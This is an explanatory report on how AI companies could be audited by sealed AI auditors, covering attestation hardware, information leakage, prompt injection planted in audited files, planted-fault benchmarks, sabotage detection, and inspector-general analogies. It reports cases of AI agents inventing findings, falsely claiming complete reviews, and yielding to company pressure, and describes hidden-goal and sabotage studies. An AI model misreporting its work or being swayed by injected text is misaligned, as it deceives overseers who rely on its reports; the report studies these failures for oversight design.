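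The prototype ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on Amazon's sealed hardware. The researchers had to compress the model to fit it in memory, and it answered 51% of questions on a general knowledge test correctly, compared with 59% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics chip. It processed fewer than two tokens a second, which is too slow to read a company's messages, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on the graphics chip. But newer graphics chips also have a sealed mode, and Duddu and He cite tests in which sealing slowed the work by less than 7%.

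*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a system of three AI agents that comes closer to an auditor of company records. One agent acts for the outsider and breaks a broad question into narrow ones. Another acts for the company and hands over files on request. The third, the auditor, sits between them, reads the files and may answer only true, false, unsure or error.

Before the audit begins, the company's agent computes a hash of every file and signs the list. If anyone changes a file after that, the hashes no longer match and the audit stops. The auditor and the company's agent both sign a running hash of everything they exchange, so neither side can later deny what the auditor read. The outsider receives only the auditor's answers. The company can unlock a full record of the auditor's reasoning, in case it needs to defend itself in court.

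Rowstron tried this on 21 computer science papers with published code, treating the code as secret. The system rated the code as implementing the paper in 18 cases, partly implementing it in two, and not implementing it in one. When Rowstron substituted the wrong paper, the system correctly answered no all 21 times. A coding agent with full access to the files gave the same answers as the system's original 21, but both ran on Google's Gemini and may have made the same mistakes.

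The system was much less consistent about matters of judgement. Three other questions concerned only the code, such as whether it was of production quality, so substituting the wrong paper should not have changed the answers, but 18 of the 63 changed. An outsider who received only one of these answers could not have known that it was a close call.

The system did better at comparing claims with facts. When Rowstron used it to audit a draft of the *Agentic Witnessing* paper, it detected that the draft described a limit on questions, which the code did not yet implement. An auditor of an AI company would look for the same kind of mismatch between a safety framework and the software meant to enforce it.

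Rowstron only simulated the sealed hardware, and the auditor sent what it read to Gemini over the internet. The experiment shows that short answers can be informative, but not whether the system keeps records confidential. OpenMined, which develops software that lets outsiders question an AI system without copying it, has tested real sealed hardware with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. Brundage and colleagues report that those trials used only small systems that were not in commercial use.

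### How much an answer reveals

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. In the chip-hours example, the regulator learns from a "no" that every run stayed within the limit, but learns nothing about what the company trained. A one-page written finding could carry thousands of bits. It might include details a rival would like to know, such as that the largest run used 6 million chip-hours, began in August and trained on video.

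Duddu and He measured how easily free text leaks by giving three small models documents with certain details marked as sensitive, then asking questions about them. At most 2% of the answers to ordinary questions repeated a sensitive detail, compared with between 57% and 100% of the answers to questions designed to extract those details. Training the models to resist extraction reduced the higher rate to between 11% and 18%, and adding a second model that checked and reworded the answers reduced it to about 1%. But the second model had a list of the sensitive details, which a company would have to prepare for millions of records. A 1% leak rate might also be too high if the auditor answered thousands of questions.

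Short answers can also leak a lot if there are enough of them. Suppose the regulator could choose a different limit each time, and knew only that the largest run used between 100,000 and 10 million chip-hours. It could work out the run's size to within 1% in nine questions by splitting the remaining range with each question.

Rowstron's system allows about 40 questions per session. Each has four possible answers, or two bits, so a session can reveal at most about 80 bits. That is too little to copy a model's weights or a 256-bit encryption key, although four sessions could reveal enough for the key. But many business secrets, such as the size of a company's largest training run, take up much less than 80 bits. The company therefore also needs to approve the questions, which Rowstron suggests as an extension.

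Even a single bit can reveal something valuable, such as whether a new training method works. Someone could, for example, train an auditor model to falsely report a violation whenever it saw that method in the records. Requiring several models from different developers to agree would make this harder. The time an answer takes can also reveal information, so Rowstron proposes making every answer take the same amount of time, such as 20 minutes.

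Very short answers also make oversight harder, because a bare "yes" leaves the company accused without an explanation. AI auditors raise enough false alarms that nobody should act on an alarm alone. The company could submit more evidence to the sealed program and have it check again. If the answer were still "yes", human inspectors could examine the run in question.

### Flaws in the hardware and the model

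Attackers can sometimes work out what a sealed processor is doing from its timing or power use, which is called a *side-channel* attack. Schnabl and colleagues cite other weaknesses, including a 2025 attack that makes a processor treat two memory addresses as one. The survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) concludes that sealed hardware is a useful but partial defence. Research on it is still weak on side channels and on protecting what agents remember between tasks. Shumailov and colleagues report that in early 2025, operators of Nvidia's sealed graphics chips had to switch them off and on again to be sure they were fully wiped.

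Everyone involved must also trust the hardware's manufacturer. Schnabl and colleagues point out that the parties could repeat an audit on hardware from several manufacturers, which would make the result harder to fake. But this would also make a leak more likely, since breaking any one of the systems would be enough to expose the secrets.

If the regulator keeps the machine, a flaw in it could expose the company's secrets. If the company keeps it, the records never leave the building, but the company has physical access to the device used to check its honesty and could exploit a flaw to hide wrongdoing.

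Attestation also restricts the choice of model. Both sides need to be able to inspect what runs, and Shumailov and colleagues note that in practice this means open-weight models. A company can run its own copy of such a model and practise deceiving it. If it found a sentence that reliably made the model answer "no", it could plant that sentence in a file for the auditor to read, an attack called *prompt injection*.

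Rowstron's system does not prevent prompt injection, but it forces the company to plant any injected text before the audit starts, and the signed record preserves the evidence. This would deter a company that feared being caught. However, only the company can unlock the full record, so the deterrent works only if a court or regulator can compel the company to unlock it.

### Records the company leaves out

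An AI auditor can examine only the records it receives, even if its hardware is perfectly secure and the model can't be tampered with. A company could run a training job of 15 million chip-hours and keep it out of the logs. The auditor would then find no such job, and its attestation would be valid. Rowstron's list of hashes has the same limitation, because the company's own agent decides which files are on it. Records can also be left out without bad faith. OpenAI was cooperating with METR, but its first set of transcripts was missing most of the relevant activity.

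Having the company commit to its records in advance can help. For example, it could give the regulator a hash of its training logs every night. The hash reveals almost nothing about the logs, but if the company later deletes or alters an entry, the logs will no longer match the hash. The company could still leave out a run that night, but it would have to do so before knowing what the auditor would ask, and staff have no reason to hide a run they don't yet realize will be embarrassing.

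The auditor can pick entries at random from the company's list of runs and ask for all the records behind them. If 5% of the entries are false, 60 random picks have about a 95% chance of including at least one false entry. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* combines such sampling with network taps, devices that capture evidence of the work the company's chips are doing. The taps matter because sampling the list can't find runs the company left off it.

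To check whether the company's logs are complete, the auditor needs a record that the company did not write. Suppose the chip manufacturer's invoices show that the company owns 20,000 chips, which could supply 43.2 million chip-hours over 90 days. The logs account for 41 million, including idle time and repairs, which leaves 2.2 million unexplained. A run hidden in that gap could not have exceeded the 10 million chip-hour limit, so the auditor can still answer "no" despite the incomplete records. If the gap were 12 million, it should answer "unsure".

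This check could miss chips the company rents elsewhere, so the regulator would also need reports from cloud providers. It could also miss a large run recorded as several small ones, so the auditor would have to check whether each run started from the previous one's results. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of compute accounting technically challenging and expect auditors at the lower assurance levels to take a company's figures on trust.

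Missing messages are harder to detect because there is no physical total to compare the messages with. The auditor could still find some gaps, since approval tickets often have consecutive numbers and an email normally exists in both the sender's and the recipient's mailbox. It could also read directly from the mail server instead of from a folder that staff had prepared. But none of this would reveal a spoken conversation. A sealed audit is therefore much better suited to measuring how much computing a company used than to finding out whether its executives ignored a warning.

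### How human auditors keep secrets

Companies already show secrets to financial auditors, security testers and potential buyers. A government can check the background of anyone who will see sensitive material and grant them a clearance. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 may require this. A clearance makes a leak less likely but does not limit what the person remembers.

A company can also require auditors to read documents on its premises, using devices it monitors. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear sites. In company mergers, a "clean team" reads the other side's confidential files but stays out of any decision where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest.

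Non-disclosure agreements deter leaks by threatening punishment, so they are weaker when nobody can prove where a leak came from. But researchers who change jobs may be a bigger risk than auditors. Casper and colleagues point out that AI companies regularly try to recruit each other's researchers, who may take more useful knowledge with them than an auditor would.

Redaction protects secrets by removing the sensitive parts of a finding before the auditor publishes it. A one-question audit releases only a single answer, but a redacted finding can keep the reasoning, which makes it easier to challenge or act on. However, the company has an incentive to remove too much, and OpenAI's terms allowed it to redact almost any non-public information from METR's report.

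Redaction would be fairer if the two sides agreed in advance on what counts as sensitive and the auditor labeled each gap with the reason for it. Where possible, they should replace a detail instead of deleting it. Changing "6 million chip-hours" to "less than 10 million", for example, hides the exact figure but keeps the finding. Casper and colleagues suggest that someone should adjudicate when a company objects to an auditor's request for information, and the same person could settle disputes over redactions. Brundage and colleagues would also send the full report to the company's board and sometimes to a regulator, so that someone outside management can see what the public version leaves out.

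Human auditors can follow up on something unexpected, talk to staff and notice that a whole category of records is missing. A sealed AI auditor can only answer the questions in its plan, but it can do so every week without anyone new learning the company's secrets. A human team could spend a few weeks on site deciding which questions matter, then set up sealed AI checks to answer them each week. One yes-or-no answer a week would release at most 52 bits a year. The team would still have to return regularly to confirm that the checks were reading the company's real systems, because the company could have moved its riskiest work to systems they didn't cover.

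## Who audits the auditor?

An AI auditor can miss problems, invent them or change its verdict for bad reasons, so someone has to check its work. But that reviewer can also be wrong, and so can whoever checks the reviewer. Adding another reviewer who is no more trustworthy than the last doesn't remove the need for a further check.

The chain of auditors can stop when checking a finding takes much less work than making it, when the tester already knows the right answer, or when a person accountable for the result repeats a sample of the work. None of these requires an infallible checker, and each lets people settle a small question themselves instead of taking a large one on trust.

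### Findings that are cheap to check

An agent might read 100,000 messages to find one showing that staff used a model before its approval. If the agent cites the exact records, a person can confirm the finding in a few minutes by opening that message and the approval ticket. A simple program can do part of this check by confirming that the agent's quotes appear in the files it cites.

In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted errors in academic papers and asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. It found 18 of 30 in a small set of papers but only 4 of 144 in a larger one. It listed errors such as "telepathic squirrel" and "quantum-powered toaster", which appeared in none of the papers, instead of reporting that it had failed. Searching the papers for those words would have exposed the inventions. This was a student project with one run per condition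 on the free version of a single model. The model had to fetch the papers from the web and may never have opened many of them. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often today's auditors invent findings, but a text search is easy enough to run on every finding.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), which used AI to look for defects in tests of AI agents, argues that missing a real defect is worse than reporting a false one, because people can check the cited evidence and dismiss false findings. This argument holds only while there are few enough findings for people to read.

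A report that finds nothing is much harder to check, because it has no evidence to cite. Confirming it directly would mean rereading all the records.

### Planted faults

A tester can instead hide known faults in the material and count how many the auditor finds. Anthropic did this in 2025 with three AI agents that look for problems in models. One agent tried to discover a goal that researchers had trained a model to keep secret. It succeeded only 13% of the time, partly because it fixated on its early guesses. When Anthropic ran many copies and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

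Another agent wrote tests for particular behaviours, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it. The last agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many transcripts it produced. With only ten behaviours, the agent's true success rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, assuming the ten were a random sample.

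*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an auditing agent on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The agent could make ten guesses per model, and it succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58% with the best extra tool. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, averaging 51% for the method that was easiest to detect and 22% for the hardest. Some tools turned up the right evidence but did not help, because the agent ignored or misread it. Testing an auditor's tools separately from the auditor is therefore not enough.

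*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) used material closer to company records. A researcher did ten AI safety projects honestly and made 12 more versions with deliberate flaws, 33 in all. The auditors could read the code, the logged commands, the results and the final report.

Human auditors had 90 minutes per project, help from AI and permission to run experiments, but fully identified the flaws 17% of the time. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% without running experiments, though there were so few projects that its lead could be due to chance. In one project, four of five human auditors fully identified one serious flaw, but none of them noticed the other two.

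The auditors were also poor at telling sabotaged projects from honest ones. Given one of each, the human auditors would rate the sabotaged one as more suspicious about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1% of projects were sabotaged, about 1.6% of the projects flagged by human auditors would be sabotaged.

These results cast doubt on the idea that putting a human reviewer at the top of the chain is enough, because people may be worse than the AI auditor at the same job. Human reviewers need an easier job, such as confirming a date or scoring the auditor against an answer key.

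A good score on planted flaws may also overstate how well an auditor would do against someone who chooses what to hide and where. No person or model identified any of the flaws in the two cases that the researcher expected to be hardest to catch. Two cases are a small sample, but a real wrongdoer could also choose the flaws they expect to be hardest to catch.

### A test for company records

*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) simulates a company and could serve as a starting point. The simulation covers 51 days and 2,904 records, of which 106 contain signs of carelessness or misconduct by three employees. A conventional program determines who did what and when, and a language model writes only the text of the messages. This prevents accidental contradictions, such as a message and a ticket that give different times for the same event. Otherwise, an auditor could lose marks for reporting a real contradiction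 that wasn't in the answer key.

About 96% of the records in Flynt's test are innocent, which makes false alarms easy to measure. Some of the ten models tested reached equally accurate final verdicts but differed about a hundredfold in how many false alarms they raised along the way. One type of fault involves logins with no activity afterwards, so the auditor has to notice that something is missing. An auditor of an AI company would need the same skill to detect that the board never received a notice.

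For an AI company, the tester could plant governance faults, such as an approval dated after a model's first use, a test result that changed before it reached the board, or a safety warning that nobody answered. The tester should also include innocent records that look similar, such as an authorized exception to the approval rule. Past cases could supply more known answers. *AuditFraudBench* (2026) takes its examples of fraud in company reports from enforcement actions. AI companies have few such cases so far, and the famous ones may be in a model's training data.

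Someone independent of the auditor's developer should write the planted faults, keep the answers secret and replace the faults after use. The test also needs many faults. If an auditor finds 70 of 100, its true detection rate is probably between 60% and 79%, a much narrower range than finding 7 of 10 would give.

A tester could also plant a few faults in the company's real records, where the auditor would find it harder to recognize a test. But a trusted outsider would have to keep a sealed list of the faults and remove them afterwards, or a fictional safety warning could end up as evidence in a lawsuit.

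### Repeating a sample by hand

Suppose an AI auditor has marked 10,000 approvals as being in order, and a person wants to know whether as many as 5% of those marks are wrong. If exactly 5% are wrong, a randomly chosen mark has a 95% chance of being right, and the chance that *n* of them are all right is 0.95 to the power *n*. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, the person needs that figure to be 5% or less:

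> 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The person therefore has to check 59 approvals. That number would be almost the same for a million approvals as for 10,000, but it would rise quickly if the errors were rarer.

| Error rate to detect | Items to check | Time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 5 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 10 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 500 hours |

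Even if all 59 sampled approvals are right, there could still be nearly 500 errors among the 10,000 approvals. Sampling is therefore much better at exposing a careless auditor than at finding a single concealed incident.

The calculation also depends on the person recognizing every error in the sample. A person who noticed only 17% of errors, the rate at which human auditors in the sabotage study fully identified the flaws, would have to check 351 items instead of 59. Repeating the work by hand therefore suits simple checks much better than judging whether research is sound. The person should choose the items at random after the auditor has finished and work without seeing the auditor's answers.

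Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that a named person sign the audit opinion and have the authority to withhold it. Signing gives that person a reason to do the checks properly, and a court or regulator can ask them how they did so, but it doesn't make them more accurate. The signature adds very little if the person has checked nothing.

### When two auditors disagree

Two AI auditors can check each other's work, much as inspectors general review one another's offices. Their disagreements are most informative when the question has a definite answer. If one reports that the board received a notice and the other that it didn't, one of them is wrong, and a person may be able to find out which by opening one email. If they disagree about whether a committee took a warning seriously, both readings may be reasonable.

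Agreement is harder to interpret, because several similar models may be worth only one or two independent votes. Suppose a company's records contain 100 problems and two auditors each find 80. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches, and the same method can estimate the number of problems. If 64 problems appear on both lists, the estimate is 80 × 80 ÷ 64 = 100. The two lists together contain 96 different problems, so about four remain. This estimate is correct if the two auditors' misses are unrelated to each other.

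If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 72 problems appear on both lists, and the estimate falls to 89. Together the lists contain 88 different problems, so only one seems to remain when 12 actually do. An audit therefore looks more complete as the auditors become more alike in what they miss.

Extra auditors can still help. When Shenoy and colleagues took the better of two human audits for each flaw, the average score, with half credit for partial answers, rose from 22% to 34%. Models also fully identified some flaws that every human auditor missed, and humans fully identified one that every model missed. But combining audits this way requires someone who can tell the right diagnoses from the wrong ones. For 13 of the 33 flaws, no human or AI report fully identified the problem.

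### Records of the auditor's own work

An auditor should also leave a record of what it did, because its final report may be wrong about that too. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents running on 12 models to review sets of files, then checked the logs to see which files they had opened. In 67.9% of reviews, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the agent either falsely reported that the review was complete or did not disclose the gap.

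Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Telling agents to divide the work among helpers led them to open more files but did not make them more honest when their reviews were incomplete. The tasks were demanding by design, so the rates may be lower on simpler ones.

Comparing a log with a list of files takes no judgement and very little computing, so a program could do it after every audit. But an agent can open a file without reading all of it. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line that appeared in no other file, and some agents that opened every file still saw less than half of the text.

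The log should include the exact model version, its instructions, its searches, the passages it read and any records it refused to examine. Ghanem and Al-Bander would also record whether each reading finished and what it left out. In one case they describe, 74 readings of public web addresses all stopped exactly at the reading program's size limit. A digital signature on such a reading would prove that nobody had altered it, but not that it covered the whole page.

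The log of an AI auditor's work has to be outside its control, since the auditor could otherwise delete evidence of its mistakes. An outsider can then rerun important checks with the same version of the auditor and the same instructions. If a rerun gives a different result, the original finding is less reliable than it seemed.

### When the company replies

Auditors usually let a company respond to a draft finding, because the finding may be wrong. This also gives the company a chance to steer the auditor. Krishnan's *Who Audits the Auditors?*, published in Strange Loop Canon, describes an experiment with 150 cases about purchasing, access permissions and the disclosure of a model's weaknesses. In each case, one AI system made a decision that its evidence did not fully support. An AI auditor gave a private verdict, received a reply in most cases, and then gave a final verdict.

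In 12% of cases, the auditor objected to the decision but then accepted it after a reply that contained no new evidence. A reminder to stay independent and rely on evidence reduced this to 4%. The auditor wrongly accepted none of the 25 decisions for which there was no reply. That comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because an auditor with a true failure rate of 12% would still have no failures in 25 cases about 4% of the time. Krishnan also made every case borderline, so the rates probably don't apply to obvious violations.

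The auditor had often noticed the missing evidence but later treated it as a caveat instead of a reason to object. Krishnan concludes that independence is a property of the system around the model, including what the auditor sees and when it may change its mind. One possible rule would let an auditor drop an objection only if the company supplies the missing evidence or the auditor explains why it was never necessary. Krishnan worries that this is too strict, because a company can sometimes make a good argument from facts the auditor already has. A simpler safeguard would be to keep both verdicts and have a person review every reversal, which would be manageable at a rate like 12%.

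### How the US inspects financial auditors

Financial auditing has faced the same regress. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that Congress created, inspects the firms that audit US public companies. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. Its inspectors re-examine selected audits and report a serious deficiency when the firm did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion, even if the company's accounts were correct.

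The PCAOB reviewed 64 audits at each of the four largest firms in 2025 (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). It found serious deficiencies in 5% of them at Deloitte and at EY, 9% at PwC and 13% at KPMG. The combined rate was 8%, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%. The PCAOB chooses audits mostly for their risk, so these rates don't apply to all of a firm's work.

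Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, doubts that the largest firms improved so quickly. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), Kramer puts the odds that chance explains the latest drop at 1 in 14,000, a figure that Claude calculated and Kramer checked. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had recently replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. A firm can privately challenge a draft finding before the board and then privately ask the SEC to review it. A PCAOB notice (2026) mentions one inspection report that the board updated after an SEC decision.

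Kramer acknowledges that a softer inspector is speculation, and EY attributes its results to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. But outsiders can't tell from the deficiency rate alone whether audits improved or inspections weakened. AI auditors have an advantage here, because an inspector can run this year's version and last year's on the same planted faults and score both against the same answer key, even if the inspector's leadership has changed.

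The PCAOB has been cautious about AI in audits. Its acting chair, George Botic, said in December 2025 that AI was improving risk assessment and making it more efficient to test whole sets of transactions, but that it could "erode qualities that go to the core" of being an effective auditor (NYSSCPA, *PCAOB's Botic Flags Opportunities and Risks in AI*, 2025). A summary by the law firm King & Spalding lists scepticism as one such quality and calls the preferred arrangement "human-in-the-lead". CalCPA, an accountants' association, notes that standards written before these tools existed still largely govern their use.

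### The case for accreditation

Under accreditation, a recognized body would decide who is qualified to run an AI audit. The White House accord of September 2026 calls for outside assessments of AI companies, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't specify who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a demanding assessor and another could hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, and both could say they had kept the same promise.

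Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, published methods and independent reviews of assessors' work. Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain customers if these rules became standard. The argument about the accord's missing definitions is still good, but Desai's commercial interest is a reason to be careful about who writes the rules and how expensive they are to follow. Desai acknowledges that high costs could exclude smaller developers.

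Accreditation can also reward good paperwork instead of accurate audits. Regular recertification did not stop Gujarat's pollution auditors from reporting false readings. The international standard ISO/IEC 42006 already includes impartiality rules for bodies that certify how organizations manage AI. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that such rules treat independence as a yes-or-no matter of people and money, so an auditor could pass even if it runs on the same model as the company it audits.

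The body that accredits an AI auditor should test the whole system on secretly planted faults and publish the system's miss and false-alarm rates. Accreditation should cover a particular model version with particular instructions and lapse when either changes, because a software update could make an AI auditor much better or worse overnight, while a human auditor's skills rarely change that fast.

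## What do inspectors general and bank examiners show?

An AI auditor that passed an accreditation test could still be removed if its findings were unwelcome. For decades, two kinds of official have worked inside the organizations they oversee, and both have faced this problem. An *inspector general* audits and investigates a US government agency from within, and reports to both the agency's head and Congress. A *resident bank examiner* works for a regulator but spends most of their time on a single large bank, often in its offices.

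No AI company or regulator appears to have given an AI system a position comparable to an inspector general's or a bank examiner's, so any lesson for AI auditors has to be inferred from how people in those jobs have fared.

### What the law gives an inspector general

In the 1970s, congressional investigators found widespread mismanagement at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, along with weak internal auditors. Congress gave that department an inspector general in 1976 and extended the model to other agencies in the Inspector General Act of 1978. The main argument for inspectors general was that auditors should not work for the managers whose programs they audit. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026), the federal government now has 70 inspectors general. The president nominates 35, subject to Senate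 confirmation, and agency heads appoint the other 35.

Inspectors general are only partly independent of the agencies they oversee. The U.S. Code places most of them under the "general supervision" of the agency's head. But the head may not stop them from starting or finishing an audit or investigation, except in some cases that involve national security.

Inspectors general also report to Congress. Twice a year, each sends a report to the agency's head, who has 30 days to pass it on and may add comments but not change the text. When an inspector general warns the agency's head of a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, the head must send the warning, known as a seven-day letter, to Congress unaltered within seven days. Under the U.S. Code, the regular reports must also describe any attempt by the agency to interfere, including through budget cuts or delays in handing over records.

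Congress has substantially amended the Inspector General Act four times. In 1988 it gave the inspectors general of the larger agencies their own budget accounts and required outside reviews of every inspector general's office. In 2008 it created a council to coordinate the offices and required notice before an inspector general is removed. The 2016 and 2022 amendments followed disputes over access to records and dismissals, respectively.

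Most of these protections have a plausible equivalent for software.

| Protection for an inspector general | Possible equivalent for an AI auditor (inferred) |
|---|---|
| Selection for integrity and skill, without regard to party | Someone outside the company chooses the model and writes its instructions |
| The agency's head may not stop an inquiry | The company cannot pause the agent or narrow its question |
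| Access to all records available to the agency | The agent reads the company's live systems, not a folder that staff prepared |
| Serious problems reach Congress unaltered | An outsider receives the original finding along with the company's comments |
| Congress sees the budget that the inspector general asked for | An outsider sees how much computing time the audit needed and how much it got |
| The president must give notice and reasons before a removal | The company must give notice before anyone changes the model, its instructions or its access |

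The seven-day letter would need the most adjustment. Inspectors general use it sparingly, but an AI auditor with a 5% false-alarm rate could produce thousands of urgent warnings a week. A person would have to confirm each problem before the seven days began.

### The dispute over "all records"

The original 1978 act gave inspectors general access to "all records" available to their agencies. For decades the Justice Department's inspector general received whatever the office asked for. In 2010 the FBI, which is part of the department, began withholding some kinds of records, including grand jury testimony, wiretap material and consumer credit information. Its lawyers argued that other laws restricted who could see these records, and that the act's general wording did not override those laws.

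The department's leaders usually granted access in the end, after deciding that a particular review would help them. This still caused delays, and it meant that the inspector general needed permission from the people under review.

In July 2015 the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, largely agreed with the FBI. Its opinion allowed the inspector general to see the restricted records for many reviews but not all. Michael Horowitz, the inspector general at the time, asked Congress to change the law, which it did in December 2016.

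The amended U.S. Code gives inspectors general access to agency records "notwithstanding any other provision of law", unless Congress has passed a law that expressly mentions the inspector general and limits that access. Most inspectors general still need the attorney general's approval for grand jury material. The attorney general has 15 days to decide, may refuse only on listed grounds such as danger to a confidential source, and must explain a refusal to Congress. The Justice Department's own inspector general is exempt from this procedure, and that exemption settled the original dispute.

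A remaining weakness is that inspectors general can subpoena documents from private companies but not from federal agencies. If an agency refuses to hand something over, the inspector general has to complain to the agency's head and then to Congress.

This lesson probably applies to AI auditors almost unchanged. A contract that promises an auditor "all records" will conflict with the company's other contracts, such as confidentiality agreements with customers, and with legal privilege for its lawyers' advice. The company's lawyers will decide which takes precedence unless the audit agreement settles it. The agreement should list the exceptions and name someone outside the company to rule on new ones within a fixed time.

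Denied access can be harder to notice when the overseer is software. Horowitz knew that the FBI had refused a request, and he complained about it for years. But an AI agent that lacks permission to open a mailbox may receive an empty list of messages and conclude that nobody wrote any. The system should therefore record every refused or failed request and send that record to an outsider, much as inspectors general must report to Congress when an agency restricts their access.

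### The dismissals of January 2025

A president can remove the inspectors general whom presidents appoint. Ronald Reagan removed all of them when he took office in 1981, but removing them at the start of a new presidency later fell out of favour, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). Donald Trump dismissed several in his first term and gave little reason beyond a loss of confidence, according to Law & Crime. Congress responded in 2022 by requiring presidents to give both houses 30 days' notice and a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" (statute quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2025). Joe Biden removed one inspector general under the new rules in 2024.

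On January 24, 2025, in the first week of his second term, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, or 18 by the Congressional Research Service's count. According to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*, they included all but two of the inspectors general at cabinet departments. Each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities". Congress had received no notice. The agencies then cut the inspectors general off from their devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Trump told reporters that some people thought some of them were unfair or not doing their jobs, and called the dismissals "a very standard thing to do".

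Eight of the fired inspectors general sued. On September 24, 2025, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law and called this "obvious", as The Washington Times (2025) reported, but she did not reinstate them. A court can order reinstatement only to prevent irreparable harm, and losing the 30 more days in office that they were entitled to by law did not meet that test, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). If she had reinstated them, Trump could also have given proper notice and dismissed them again a month later.

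Reyes paused the rest of the case until the Supreme Court decided whether Congress could protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without cause. On June 29, 2026, the court held that Congress could not, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains. The effect on inspectors general is unclear, since a president has never needed cause to remove most of them, but the decision may prevent Congress from adding such a requirement. In July 2026 Reyes told both sides to prepare for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. By then the plaintiffs had been out of office for almost 18 months, and the government had nominated replacements for at least four of them.

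Besides the dismissals, many posts have stayed vacant through 2025 and 2026, and some offices now have political appointees in management jobs, which the Congressional Research Service describes as a marked break with precedent. It also cites an analysis by the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service, which found that some offices issued far fewer reports than usual in the six months to March 2026. Staff cuts across the government may explain part of the drop.

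Acting inspectors general often fill vacancies. Critics worry that someone who wants the job permanently has a reason not to upset the agency. Some permanent inspectors general disagree, and told Congress's auditors that acting ones are usually career staff with the same legal powers and standards.

### How to notice that an AI auditor has gone

The 2022 rule failed to protect the inspectors general because breaking it had few consequences. A contract that only requires a company to give 30 days' notice before replacing its AI auditor would have the same weakness. The contract would work better if the company needed an outsider's consent to replace the auditor, or if a regulator treated the company as unaudited from the day it broke the agreement. The constitutional limits on Congress's power over presidential appointees would not prevent a private contract from including such terms.

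An AI agent has no career to protect, so nobody can make it drop an inquiry by threatening its job. But a company that can quietly change the agent could stop the inquiry that way.

The dismissed officials knew at once that they had lost their jobs. They sued, and newspapers covered the case. Staff can make an AI auditor much less useful without dismissing anyone, for example by replacing its model with a cheaper one, adding a sentence to its instructions or moving an important archive to a system it cannot open. The auditor would still deliver a report every week, but it would list fewer problems, and an outsider might think the company had improved.

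An attestation, as in a sealed audit, could reveal a change to the model or its instructions, but not a missing archive. So the auditor could also send a signed daily list of the systems it had been able to open. A missing or suddenly shorter list would be as noticeable as an inspector general being locked out of the building. Nobody has shown that these measures would work against a company that wanted to weaken its auditor.

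An AI auditor could be much easier to reinstate than a human official. Reyes worried that reinstating the officials would be disruptive and that they might be back for only a month. An outsider with a saved copy of an AI auditor could restore it in minutes, along with its notes on unfinished inquiries. But the copy would be useless if the company refused to reconnect it to the records.

### Who oversees the inspectors general

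Inspectors general belong to the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency, which trains their staff, recommends candidates for vacant posts and runs a public website of their reports. Its Integrity Committee handles allegations of misconduct against inspectors general and their senior staff. Four inspectors general, an FBI representative and the head of the government's ethics office sit on the committee. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the committee make its procedures and reporting more consistent.

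The council also organizes peer reviews, in which one inspector general's office checks whether another follows professional standards. The reviewed office must publish the results and list any recommendations it has not yet carried out. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objects that these reviews measure compliance with standards, not the quality of the office's work. For example, an office could document every interview properly but spend the year on trivial questions.

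AI auditors could easily end up with the same kind of peer review. One developer could confirm that another had logged its agent's searches and kept the right records, and both could pass without anyone learning how many problems the agents miss. Tests with planted faults would measure that directly.

The council is also vulnerable because of how it is funded. Its members pay for it mainly out of their own budgets, but the White House budget office has to release the money. In September 2025 that office refused, and the council shut down for more than a month. Its website and the reports on it went offline, as did the sites of several inspectors general, including online forms people use to report fraud. The budget office released the money in November. In July 2026 House Republicans proposed a bill to abolish the council.

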